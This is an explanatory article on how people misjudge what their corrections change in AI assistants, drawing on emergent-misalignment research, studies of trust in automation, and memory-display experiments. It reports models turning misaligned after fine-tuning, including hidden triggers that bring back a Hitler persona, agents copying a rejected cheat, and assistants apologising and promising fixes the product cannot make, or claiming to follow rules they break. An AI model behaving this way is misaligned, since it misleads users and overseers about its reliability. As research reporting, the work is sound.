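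But some of the misbehaviour can return after inoculation if a prompt repeats or resembles the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the same format as the training examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most of the models. When the researchers added that instruction to the prompt when testing, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models claimed to be Hitler even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

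These results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt caused far fewer problems. The experiments were also small and used fine-tuning on examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers helped, as did including reasoning. In one test, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers instead of another model's. So Anthropic's method is probably safer than the Hitler experiment suggests, but it may still leave hidden cues.

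Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in the same way. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

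### The case for thinking about character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a way to predict results like these. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting human writing requires it. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they suggest asking what sort of person would give the example's answer to its request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that person.

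Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless and might well give dangerous medical advice too, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a security class is just being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to two children who may do much the same things. One is praised for bullying and learns to be a bully, while the other is praised for playing a bully in the school play and doesn't.

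This explains why the same code had such different effects, but the explanation came after the results had surprised researchers. Evidence from inside models is more convincing. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in emergently misaligned versions. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. These findings are some evidence for the "bad character" that doesn't depend on the bad behaviour it is supposed to explain.

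Another experiment trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German. This would make sense if the model had learned a fact about a character and could then respond as that character.

Mistakes that no person would make are harder for the theory to explain. Models with advanced mathematical abilities have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model is trying to play a competent character and failing, as a bad actor might. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as poor acting, it is hard to say what would prove the theory wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel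 made a similar criticism of "complacency".

Marks and colleagues say they don't know how much the theory leaves out, and they give an example of what it could miss. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who lies about them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, neither character is dishonest, but the system still deceives its users, and someone who judged it by the Assistant's honesty wouldn't see the problem.

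### The case against relying on it

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on human comparisons. They used software to find abstracts with at least one sentence that treated a system like a person, meaning that "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". The share of such abstracts among papers about language models rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. These figures don't show whether the habit does any harm.

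Ibrahim and Cheng's better evidence is a set of methods that work well without resembling anything people do. Dividing text into tokens seems natural to a reader but makes models sensitive to spelling errors. Models that process raw bytes, the units in which computers store text, have shown promise in avoiding this. Other researchers have had models do their intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of written sentences. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite work showing that models do worse on tasks and examples that are improbable given their training data. Tests designed for people can easily miss such failures because they weren't written to detect them.

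Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that comparing models to people has also been productive. Training on human preferences and asking models to reason step by step both came partly from thinking about people. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use approaches that draw on such comparisons as well as approaches that don't.

One of their objections arguably helps the other side. They warn that training a model to seem human can bring unwanted traits along with the wanted ones, and cite a study which found that training models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic. The result is a good reason to be careful about building warm assistants, but we might also predict it by thinking about people, since a warm person may be reluctant to tell a friend that he is wrong.

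The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend describing a model's behaviour as role-play, and cite two earlier papers that Marks and colleagues also list among the sources of their idea. Marks and colleagues warn against attributing beliefs and goals to the underlying model, and use such language only for the character. The two papers mainly disagree about whether human comparisons should be the usual starting point.

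Tan and colleagues offer a partial explanation of inoculation that doesn't rely on the idea of a character. An instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer less surprising, so training changes the model less. In the two-leaflet example, the gradient was 1 − P, which is 0.5 for an answer with a 50% chance but only 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. If the instruction has already made Spanish almost certain, the examples barely push the model towards Spanish, and it goes back to English when the instruction is removed.

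This is a better explanation of how much a model changes than of which habits change together. Nothing in the formula connects insecure code with praise for Nazis. That connection presumably comes from what the model had already learned about people, so both explanations may be right.

### Which comparisons with people worked

| What we might expect from a person | What happened with models |
|---|---|
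| Someone who secretly does harm in one job may do harm elsewhere | Training on insecure code led to harmful answers on other subjects |
| Doing something on request says less about character than doing it unasked | This held on standard test questions, but some models misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training examples |
| Someone who knows facts about a role can play it | The model answered in German as Pangolin |
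| Praise for progress helps a learner improve | This depended on whether the training method compared actions with the learner's usual behaviour |
| A learner can work out the reason for a penalty | The score contained no reason, and the model could learn from anything the penalised answers had in common |
| Someone who has reformed behaves better at work as well as in conversation | Safety training fixed chat-like tests but left much of the misalignment in some agent tests |
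| Telling someone never to play a part won't make them play it | The instruction brought back the Hitler character in some models |
| Odd taste in music isn't a sign of bad character | Training on unusual tastes produced some misaligned answers |

The comparisons did best at predicting which traits go together. This makes sense, because models learn from human writing, in which a person who betrays a client often lies too. The comparisons did worst at predicting where a lesson would apply. We expect a person's morals to stay the same from one situation to another, but the fish-recipe model behaved well until someone mentioned fishing. A developer who thought of it as a person might guess that poisoned recipes would lead to other harmful advice, but would have little reason to check whether it answered questions about a fishing trip differently from questions about a road trip.

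## How do these mistakes distort trust and oversight?

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. A person is badly calibrated if they double-check every sum on a working calculator or never check a chatbot's facts. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it slightly differently, as the match between a system's capabilities and a person's trust, which they treat as an attitude. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what people intend to do, which they then do unless something like a lack of time prevents it. A false belief about feedback enters at the start of this sequence.

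Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, describe two ways people get their reliance on automation wrong. Over-reliance, which they call misuse, can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly. Under-reliance, which they call disuse, means neglecting or underusing a system. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

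The woman with the leaflet could make either mistake. If she thinks her ban has permanently fixed the assistant, she may stop checking its sources. If the supplement seller's website turns up again in a new chat, she may decide that the assistant ignores her, and give up on it or stop correcting it, even though corrections often work within a conversation. Lee and See also describe how specific trust is, meaning how far a person distinguishes between a system's functions. Both of her possible conclusions, that the assistant learns and that it doesn't listen, are too general. She would do best to trust it to follow her ban for the next few messages but not next month.

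### The cost of a fix that didn't work

In an invented example, an insurance company's AI assistant writes 1,000 claim summaries a week, and 100 of them are wrong. When the company's reviewer reads a wrong summary, she spots the error 90% of the time. If she reads all 1,000, she catches 90 errors and misses 10.

She notices that the assistant often confuses the date of an accident with the date of the claim. She explains the mistake in a chat, the assistant apologises, and she believes she has solved the problem. The next week she reads only a random 20% of the summaries, which is 200. But the assistant writes each summary in a new conversation that doesn't include her explanation, so 100 are wrong again. About 20 of these are in her sample. She catches 18 of them, which leaves 82 wrong summaries uncaught.

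If *E* is the number of errors, *s* the share of summaries she reads and *c* the share of errors she spots when she reads them, then:

errors missed = *E* × (1 − *s* × *c*)

The formula also shows how well a correction would have to work to justify the lighter check. With *s* at 20% and *c* at 90%, she misses 82% of the errors. To miss only 10, as she did when she read everything, she would need the correction to have cut the errors from 100 to about 12. Halving the errors would be impressive, but she would still miss 41.

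The lighter check can also make it look as if the correction worked. She found 90 errors in the first week and 18 in the second, but she read fewer summaries in the second week. She would have to divide the errors by the number of summaries she read to see that the rate was 9% both times.

Suppose another reviewer corrects the assistant, sees the same mistake the next day and decides to write all 1,000 summaries himself. If he gets 3% of them wrong, 30 wrong summaries go out, compared with 10 if he had kept the assistant and checked every summary. He would be right to abandon it if he had the time and made mistakes in fewer than 1% of summaries, but he can't tell whether that's the case just from believing that the assistant ignored him.

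The cut from reading everything to reading 20% is an assumption. No experiment seems to measure how much less people check a chat assistant after they think they have corrected it. Researchers have tested other parts of the sequence, and some of the results don't fit it very well.

### Correcting a system can make people trust it less

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people trusted a system less after correcting it. They had 153 people review 90 photographs in three rounds. A system had supposedly drawn boxes around the human faces, but the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and included mistakes.

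Some participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it "updated". The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and understood that their answers would go to the researchers. The system's accuracy followed a fixed plan regardless of what participants did. It rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

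People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because fixing a mistake takes effort and makes the mistake easier to remember. They had expected trust to rise when the system improved after feedback and fall when it didn't, because people in human teams trust a leader more for considering their input and less for ignoring it.

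People took improvement as a sign that the system was using their feedback. Among those who corrected boxes, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system used their input correctly than people who saw it stay the same. But the researchers had arranged the rise in advance, so the corrections didn't cause it.

A weakness of this experiment was that only the people who corrected boxes were told that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the effect of giving corrections from the effect of being told in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In their first experiment, with 107 people and accuracy fixed at 80%, being told that the system was updating had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

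That would count against the idea that thinking "I fixed that" makes people relax, but the test was weak. People who heard about the updates rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, only slightly above the midpoint, so many may not have believed it. Two of the four groups also came from the 2020 study. The paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered trust, but the difference in trust wasn't significant in this experiment. There was clearer evidence that people who corrected boxes thought the system had gotten worse.

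The other two experiments are closer to what chat users do, because they involved text and some matters of opinion. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some participants could rewrite the list. The program was right 80% of the time in every round, but the 144 online workers in one experiment and the 94 students in the other thought it became more accurate over time.

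People in the groups that gave no feedback thought so too, although the researchers hadn't told them to expect any change. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants may have gradually accepted the program's reasoning. If something similar happens with chat assistants, a user who has corrected one for a month could think her corrections had improved it when she had only grown used to it.

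None of these experiments used a language model or measured how carefully people later checked the system's work. Participants also corrected one mistake after another for several minutes, whereas a chat user may correct one mistake, get a friendly reply and move on. So the drop in trust may not carry over to chat, but it shows that we can't assume correcting a system makes people complacent.

### Trust after an apology

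Robotics researchers have done many experiments on trust repair, meaning attempts to restore trust after a mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2022) list apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the four usual methods. They also suggest that a robot could damage trust by ignoring or rejecting a person's feedback, but note that research on robots had not explicitly examined this possibility.

The evidence on the four methods is mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes one study of a robot that helped people navigate, in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other experiments in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than a denial, and a denial was sometimes worse than no attempt at repair. It also cites evidence that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it makes another mistake after a simpler repair.

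Words also seem less effective at restoring trust after repeated mistakes. In *Three strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert found that none of the four methods fully restored trust after three mistakes, according to a University of Michigan release. Esterwood said that even a robot that has adapted after a mistake may not get the chance to do better, and Robert noted that people may try to work around or bypass the robot. This would be under-reliance, but they were describing possible consequences, and the release doesn't report any measurements of them.

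Restoring trust improves calibration only if the system deserves that trust, but most of these studies treat restored trust as a success. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes two messages from a delivery robot. In one, the robot apologises and promises that the mistake won't happen again. In the other, it explains that its cameras were smudged and that a member of staff has cleaned the lens. Someone could check the lens, and cleaning it would be a reason to trust the robot more. The promise alone gives no such reason, and if it restores trust in an unchanged robot, people's calibration gets worse.

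There is less evidence on chatbots, but Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested how people react when a chatbot corrects its own mistake. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants learned the truth from a web page, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

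Drew, Dr. Kerry and the web page all corrected the false belief about equally well. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when it came from Dr. Kerry and 4.76 when it came from the web page. They also rated Drew's expertise higher. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said it reinforced their trust in Drew to give accurate information.

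Reacting this way to a person would be reasonable, since someone who catches his own mistakes probably makes fewer lasting ones. But Drew was following a plan to give false information and correct it later, so its true correction was no evidence that its next claim would be true. Because every group received a correction before rating Drew, the experiment compares the three methods but can't show that Drew's correction produced more trust than no correction would have.

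A chat user's situation differs in another way, because she finds the mistake herself and the assistant then agrees with her. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a chatbot made a mistake, the user pointed it out, and the chatbot gave one of three scripted apologies. The researchers compared which style people preferred, but everyone received an apology, so the study can't show whether apologising raises trust. Some participants found the responses too long.

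Showing an improvement may work better than promising one. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which showing people that the system had improved raised trust above its starting level, while no purely verbal method fully restored trust after repeated mistakes. It is encouraging that people seem to respond to the right kind of evidence when they can see it, but a chat user usually can't see whether next month's answers will be better and has to rely on what the chatbot says.

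### Controls that don't work

People might also trust a system too much because it gives them buttons to press. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues studied settings that were supposed to adjust a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had such settings, whether or not the settings worked. Researchers call a setting that does nothing a placebo control.

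Users often blamed themselves when the feed didn't do what they expected, even when the settings were random. A chat user who blames her own wording could likewise keep believing that her corrections work, however often they fail.

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and some had an identical-looking slider that showed a random selection. Others had no slider, or only a button that swapped the first two posts.

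The original study found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, even the largest difference between groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. Only people who used a slider seemed more satisfied, and 28% of those with the placebo slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider helped people by giving them something new to read. In the newer experiment, people could keep scrolling. If this is right, some of the original "placebo" effect came from a real benefit.

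General research on choice also suggests caution. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports that, across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted.

We shouldn't assume that a thumbs-down button gives people much of a false sense of control. The feed experiments measured satisfaction and feelings of control, not trust in a chatbot's answers. A person could enjoy pressing the button and still check every fact. The sliders also changed the feed immediately, while a thumbs-down on a chat reply usually has no visible effect. Hsu and colleagues recommend studying controls whose effects are delayed or not visible to users.

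### YouTube's buttons

The best measurement of whether feedback does what people want comes from *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. The study tested four ways of telling YouTube that you don't want a video. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension, which gave most of them a "Stop Recommending" button.

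In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly decided what the button did. For some people it sent YouTube a dislike, for others it sent one of three other signals, and for a placebo group it did nothing. The researchers then looked at how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model estimated it for many more.

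| What pressing the button did | Share of unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Asked YouTube not to recommend the channel | 43% |
| Removed the video from the watch history | 29% |
| Sent a dislike | 12% |
| Sent "Not interested" | 11% |

One participant removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next few months, YouTube recommended a video about a dad who drank a lava lamp, many similar videos, and the cookie dough video again. Another participant complained that "the algorithm seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long".

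Mozilla exaggerates its own results when it says people are right to feel that the controls don't change their recommendations at all. One button prevents 43% of unwanted recommendations, which is disappointing but far from useless, and someone who gives up on it will see more of what she doesn't want. Most of the unwanted videos still appear, so she can easily conclude that pressing the button did nothing. To tell whether it worked, she would need to know what YouTube would have recommended otherwise, which is why the study had a placebo group.

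The low figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Mozilla acknowledges that one click may not be enough reason to suppress every future video on a subject. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This may satisfy a user who wants to avoid one video, but it won't satisfy someone who presses the same button to avoid the whole subject.

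*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), a later test with scripted accounts, found that "Not interested" worked best, although it had come last in Mozilla's study. The results may differ because scripts press a button more consistently than people do, or because YouTube had changed. Either way, one study isn't a good reason to give up on the button. The paper also reports that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US didn't know such buttons existed.

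YouTube adjusts recommendations for each person, so we can't apply these percentages to chat assistants. But researchers could copy the method by randomly deciding whether a product saves a user's correction, then measuring how often the mistake returns and how carefully the user checks for it. This would test the whole sequence from the false belief to the missed error.

### "The model has been told"

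In an organisation, one person's mistaken belief can change how much other people check. Suppose a furniture shop's AI assistant tells a customer she has 90 days to return a sofa, when the limit is 30. A support manager opens the conversation, corrects the assistant and gets an apology. He closes the incident with the note "the model has been told".

He may have added a sentence to the context of one conversation, or perhaps saved an entry to his own account. Neither would help the next customer who asks about sofas. If he had changed the instructions that the assistant receives in every customer conversation, his note would describe a real change, although the assistant could still sometimes get the limit wrong. If he had reported the mistake to the developer, his note would describe something that might help in a later version.

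The four cases look the same in the incident log. A colleague who reads it a month later sees only a closed incident, without the apology that might have made the manager wonder, and may take returns off the list of subjects to check. This is an inference from how organisations keep records and how assistants work. No experiment seems to have tested how such a record affects later checks.

Aviation has a similar problem with local fixes. Training managers told Woods and Sarter, "We've handled that problem with a policy." After an incident, an organisation might issue a bulletin, change a checklist or add training. Woods and Sarter think such measures can help a little but don't address the wider failures of coordination between crews and automation. Telling a model about a mistake is a weaker fix than sending pilots a bulletin, because a pilot can remember the bulletin on the next flight.

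A reviewer who rejects an AI agent's work can make the same mistake. Her rejection keeps bad code out of the product, which may be all she needs. But if she also thinks the agent has learned from it, she may check its next submission less carefully. In Vaid's experiments, some agents copied a cheat that had been rejected, which suggests that she should be especially careful if other agents can read the rejected code.

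Many organisations also require a named person to sign off an AI system's work, which can make people more careful because they know they will have to answer for mistakes. But a signature doesn't show how much the signer read. Suppose the insurance company requires two people to sign off its 1,000 summaries, and each reads a random 20%, partly because the other is also checking. The first misses 82 errors and the second misses about 67 of those, so the company sends out nearly seven times as many wrong summaries as it did when one person read everything.

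### What the EU requires overseers to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that employers use to screen job applicants and those that banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. A chat assistant isn't high-risk under the Act just because it can make mistakes, so the woman writing her leaflet has no duties under this article.

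The provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
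- intervene or stop it safely

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The date when these duties apply has been uncertain. The 2024 text of the Act set it at 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should therefore check the date in the current version.

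Article 14 doesn't explicitly require overseers to know what their corrections change. Its requirement that they understand a system's limitations arguably covers this, since being unable to learn from a correction is an important limitation. The article also warns about relying too much on a system but not about relying on it too little, as when an overseer gives up on a useful system because it "ignored" him.

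Being able to override an AI system's output could itself encourage people to believe they have corrected the system. Suppose a recruiter sees that an AI system has rejected a qualified applicant because of a gap in her career, and he puts her back on the shortlist. He has exercised the oversight the law requires, and she gets her interview. But unless someone also changes the system, it may reject the next applicant with a career gap for the same reason. If the recruiter thinks his decision has already fixed the problem, he has less reason to check for it.

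## What helps people judge what their feedback changed?

The recruiter who put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist could find out in three ways whether he had also changed the system. He could learn how it works, look at a display of what his decision changed, or give it another qualified applicant with a career gap and see what happens. Experiments on teaching people how a system works have had mixed results. The evidence for displays is more encouraging, but the best evidence comes from one experiment with a coding agent. Testing works even for someone who doesn't know how the system works, but it takes more trials than most people would expect.

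### Teaching people how it works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better understanding of how an AI system works helps people catch its mistakes. Of 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants, half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it works, for example that a language model continues the text on the page and software then filters its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which the researchers had rigged so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

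People who had watched the longer video understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more mistakes. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to how much they wrote. The researchers had expected the opposite, which is also what their eight-person pilot had suggested. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked were faulty, compared with 22% for the others.

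Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent and led people to trust it too much. Language may also have played a part, since only 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. The experiment was small and its pilot went the other way, so it is weak evidence that teaching makes people careless. But it does suggest that we can't count on an explanation to make people careful, and nothing in the longer video would have helped them spot a misspelt word.

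Teaching may work better when it covers what a person's own feedback does. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio service they could correct by rating songs or telling it what to prefer and avoid. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half also had a 15-minute lesson on how the service used their feedback, including how it decided that two artists were similar.

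The extra lesson gave people more accurate mental models of the service, which they still had five days later. People who had only learned the controls understood the service no better after five days of using it, but their average confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. Chat users could easily become surer of a theory in the same way, just by holding it for a while.

The extra lesson didn't make people significantly more satisfied with the music. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that correcting the service had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only about 7% of the variation in answers. Perhaps they understood more because they had put more thought into their corrections.

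More general lessons about AI can make people suspicious without making them better at telling good answers from bad. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian students solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students who had first read a short text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19% for the others. Peters and Scharlau urged people to distrust an AI system's advice on classifying images. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, this didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

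Practice seems to help more. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe a two-hour workshop in which French pupils aged 13 to 15 tried prompts, judged the answers and revised the prompts. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. After accepting one of these weak prompts, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who hadn't attended. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so some of the difference may come from which pupils were in each group.

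Users also can't fix some problems just by understanding them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for surviving an emergency, first alone and then with GPT-4o's help. Some participants learned ways to avoid mere agreement, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism. Afterwards GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrong items in the same positions as the user had, but it recommended those items about as often as before. The users' final rankings were no better.

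Researchers also need to measure what people do, because questionnaires can be misleading. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a training exercise raised people's scores on an AI literacy test but didn't significantly change their ratings on recognising AI persuasion. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

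None of these lessons covered what happens to a correction typed into a chat assistant. The radio experiment suggests that a short lesson on this could work, but it would need to be about the product the person uses, and someone would have to update it whenever the product changed.

### Showing what changed

A product could instead attach a record to each correction. When the woman with the leaflet bans the supplement seller's website, she might see something like this beside the reply:

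| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the product save? | "Don't cite this website in health leaflets" |
| Where is it? | In this chat and in your saved memory |
| How long will it last? | In memory, until you delete it or an update replaces it |
| Whom does it affect? | You, in later chats. Other people's assistants haven't changed |
| How can you undo it? | Delete the note here. Deleting the chat won't remove it |
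| When did a reply last use it? | Not yet |

If the product had saved nothing, the record would show "This chat only". That might be the most useful message, since the assistant's apology could easily lead users to think something had been saved. The product's software would have to fill in the record by checking what it had stored, because a record written by the language model would be no more reliable than the apology. O'Brien and colleagues likewise conclude that products should show users what an assistant can do through some channel other than the conversation.

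Current memory pages show parts of this record, but users usually have to go looking for them. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes something close to it, a memory system with "privacy receipts" and expiry times for individual entries. The complete record is only a proposal, and experiments so far have tested parts of it or different displays.

Zhang, Li and colleagues report the most relevant experiment in *MemoSync* (2026). They first interviewed 12 programmers who regularly used coding agents, and 11 said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular note. One had asked his agent why it hadn't followed his rules. It apologised, promised to fix the problem and "then it made the same mistake again."

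The researchers' system, also called MemoSync, asks the programmer to approve each new note, lists the notes it will give the agent for the next task, and marks where the agent refers to them as it works. Afterwards, a separate run of the model checks whether the agent followed each note, because an agent can say it is following a rule while breaking it. In the researchers' example, the rule is to store prices as whole cents, and the check catches the agent recording $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250.

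In the experiment, 132 people used the same coding agent to build two rental websites. A third used MemoSync, a third let the agent manage its own memory, and a third shared a text file of notes with the agent. After each session, they rated how fully the agent had applied each note, and the researchers used another model to rate how fully it actually had. On a five-point scale, the two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file. MemoSync's users also built better websites, scoring 60% of the available points, compared with 48% for automatic memory and 51% for the text file.

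People with the text file could read all of it, but they had the least accurate beliefs about what the agent had stored. Being able to inspect a long list of notes evidently isn't enough to know what's in memory. MemoSync's users looked at memory information about 70 times on average, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups, but they didn't report a heavier workload. This is probably because MemoSync showed them the relevant notes.

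This is good evidence that such displays can help, but MemoSync added several features at once, so we don't know which ones helped or whether a simple record would do as well. The errors were also small in every group, and people overestimated the effect of their notes about as much as they underestimated it. So the experiment doesn't support the idea that users generally think their notes do more than they do. But these people rated a list of notes right after a session in which the agent had followed most of them. Someone who corrects a chatbot and comes back a month later has much less information to judge by.

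A record that appeared only after corrections would also miss most of what products save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories and found that only 4% came from an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". The search could have missed requests worded differently, but most of the memories probably came from things people mentioned without asking ChatGPT to save them. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 participants didn't know that the assistant was using stored memory.

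A display can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes a tool that highlights stored notes conflicting with a new instruction. If the physics student asked for metric units, it might highlight an old note that he prefers inches. In two pilot studies with a total of nine users, people sometimes checked only the highlighted notes. They wanted the tool to highlight too much rather than too little, since they could quickly dismiss a false alarm but might never find a conflict it had missed.

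Higher trust doesn't prove that a display works. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed chatbots with or without a display of the chatbot's personality traits. The display increased their trust in their chatbots but didn't change their designs. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which people judged chatbots with memory more favourably when they could see the memory. Neither result shows that people became better at predicting what a chatbot would do. MemoSync's test is more useful because it compared what people believed with what the agent had done.

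### Making assistants less human

Another proposal is to make assistants sound less like people. An assistant could stop apologising, avoid "I" and answer a correction with "Website removed from draft". Warm replies make chatbots seem more human, so plainer ones might weaken the impression that someone has learned from the correction.

A more mechanical assistant would also have drawbacks. People can use an assistant without training because they already know how to explain what they want to another person, and within a conversation this usually works. A more mechanical assistant might discourage them from explaining what was wrong, which often improves the next draft. It would also be a poor companion for someone who uses it for comfort. People can also misjudge a machine that has no friendly manner, as the pilots did with their autothrottle. And after reading "Website removed from draft",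 the woman still wouldn't know what will happen next week.

A narrower change would remove most of the harm with far fewer drawbacks. The assistant could stay polite but stop promising things the product can't do. For example, "Sorry about that. I've taken it out of this draft" is friendly, and it's true if the website is gone. The assistant should say "I'll never use it again" only if the product has some way of making that true, and few products do.

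Rismani and colleagues' interviews also suggest that designers should pay more attention to what people can do than to how the assistant sounds. People in both groups felt in control of the writing assistant mainly because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted, reject them and edit the text. One compared using it to asking a friend for help, but she could still delete what she didn't like.

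### Testing whether it changed

Suppose the assistant cites the supplement seller's website in 20% of leaflets. The woman notices it in one, bans the website and asks for a new leaflet in a fresh chat. The new leaflet doesn't cite the website, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the ban had no effect. People usually correct a mistake just after seeing it, so almost any correction will seem to fix a mistake that happens only occasionally.

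Few users seem to check further. When O'Brien and colleagues looked through 500 programming conversations, they didn't see many in which a user repeated the same prompt. A proper test would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the request that failed and decide what counts as a failure.
2. Without the correction in place, make the request in about 20 fresh chats to estimate how often it fails.
3. Add the correction and repeat the request in more fresh chats.
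4. Try other wordings of the request, both with and without the correction.
5. Make some requests that the correction shouldn't affect, and check that the answers haven't got worse.
6. Test again after a major change to the model or the product.

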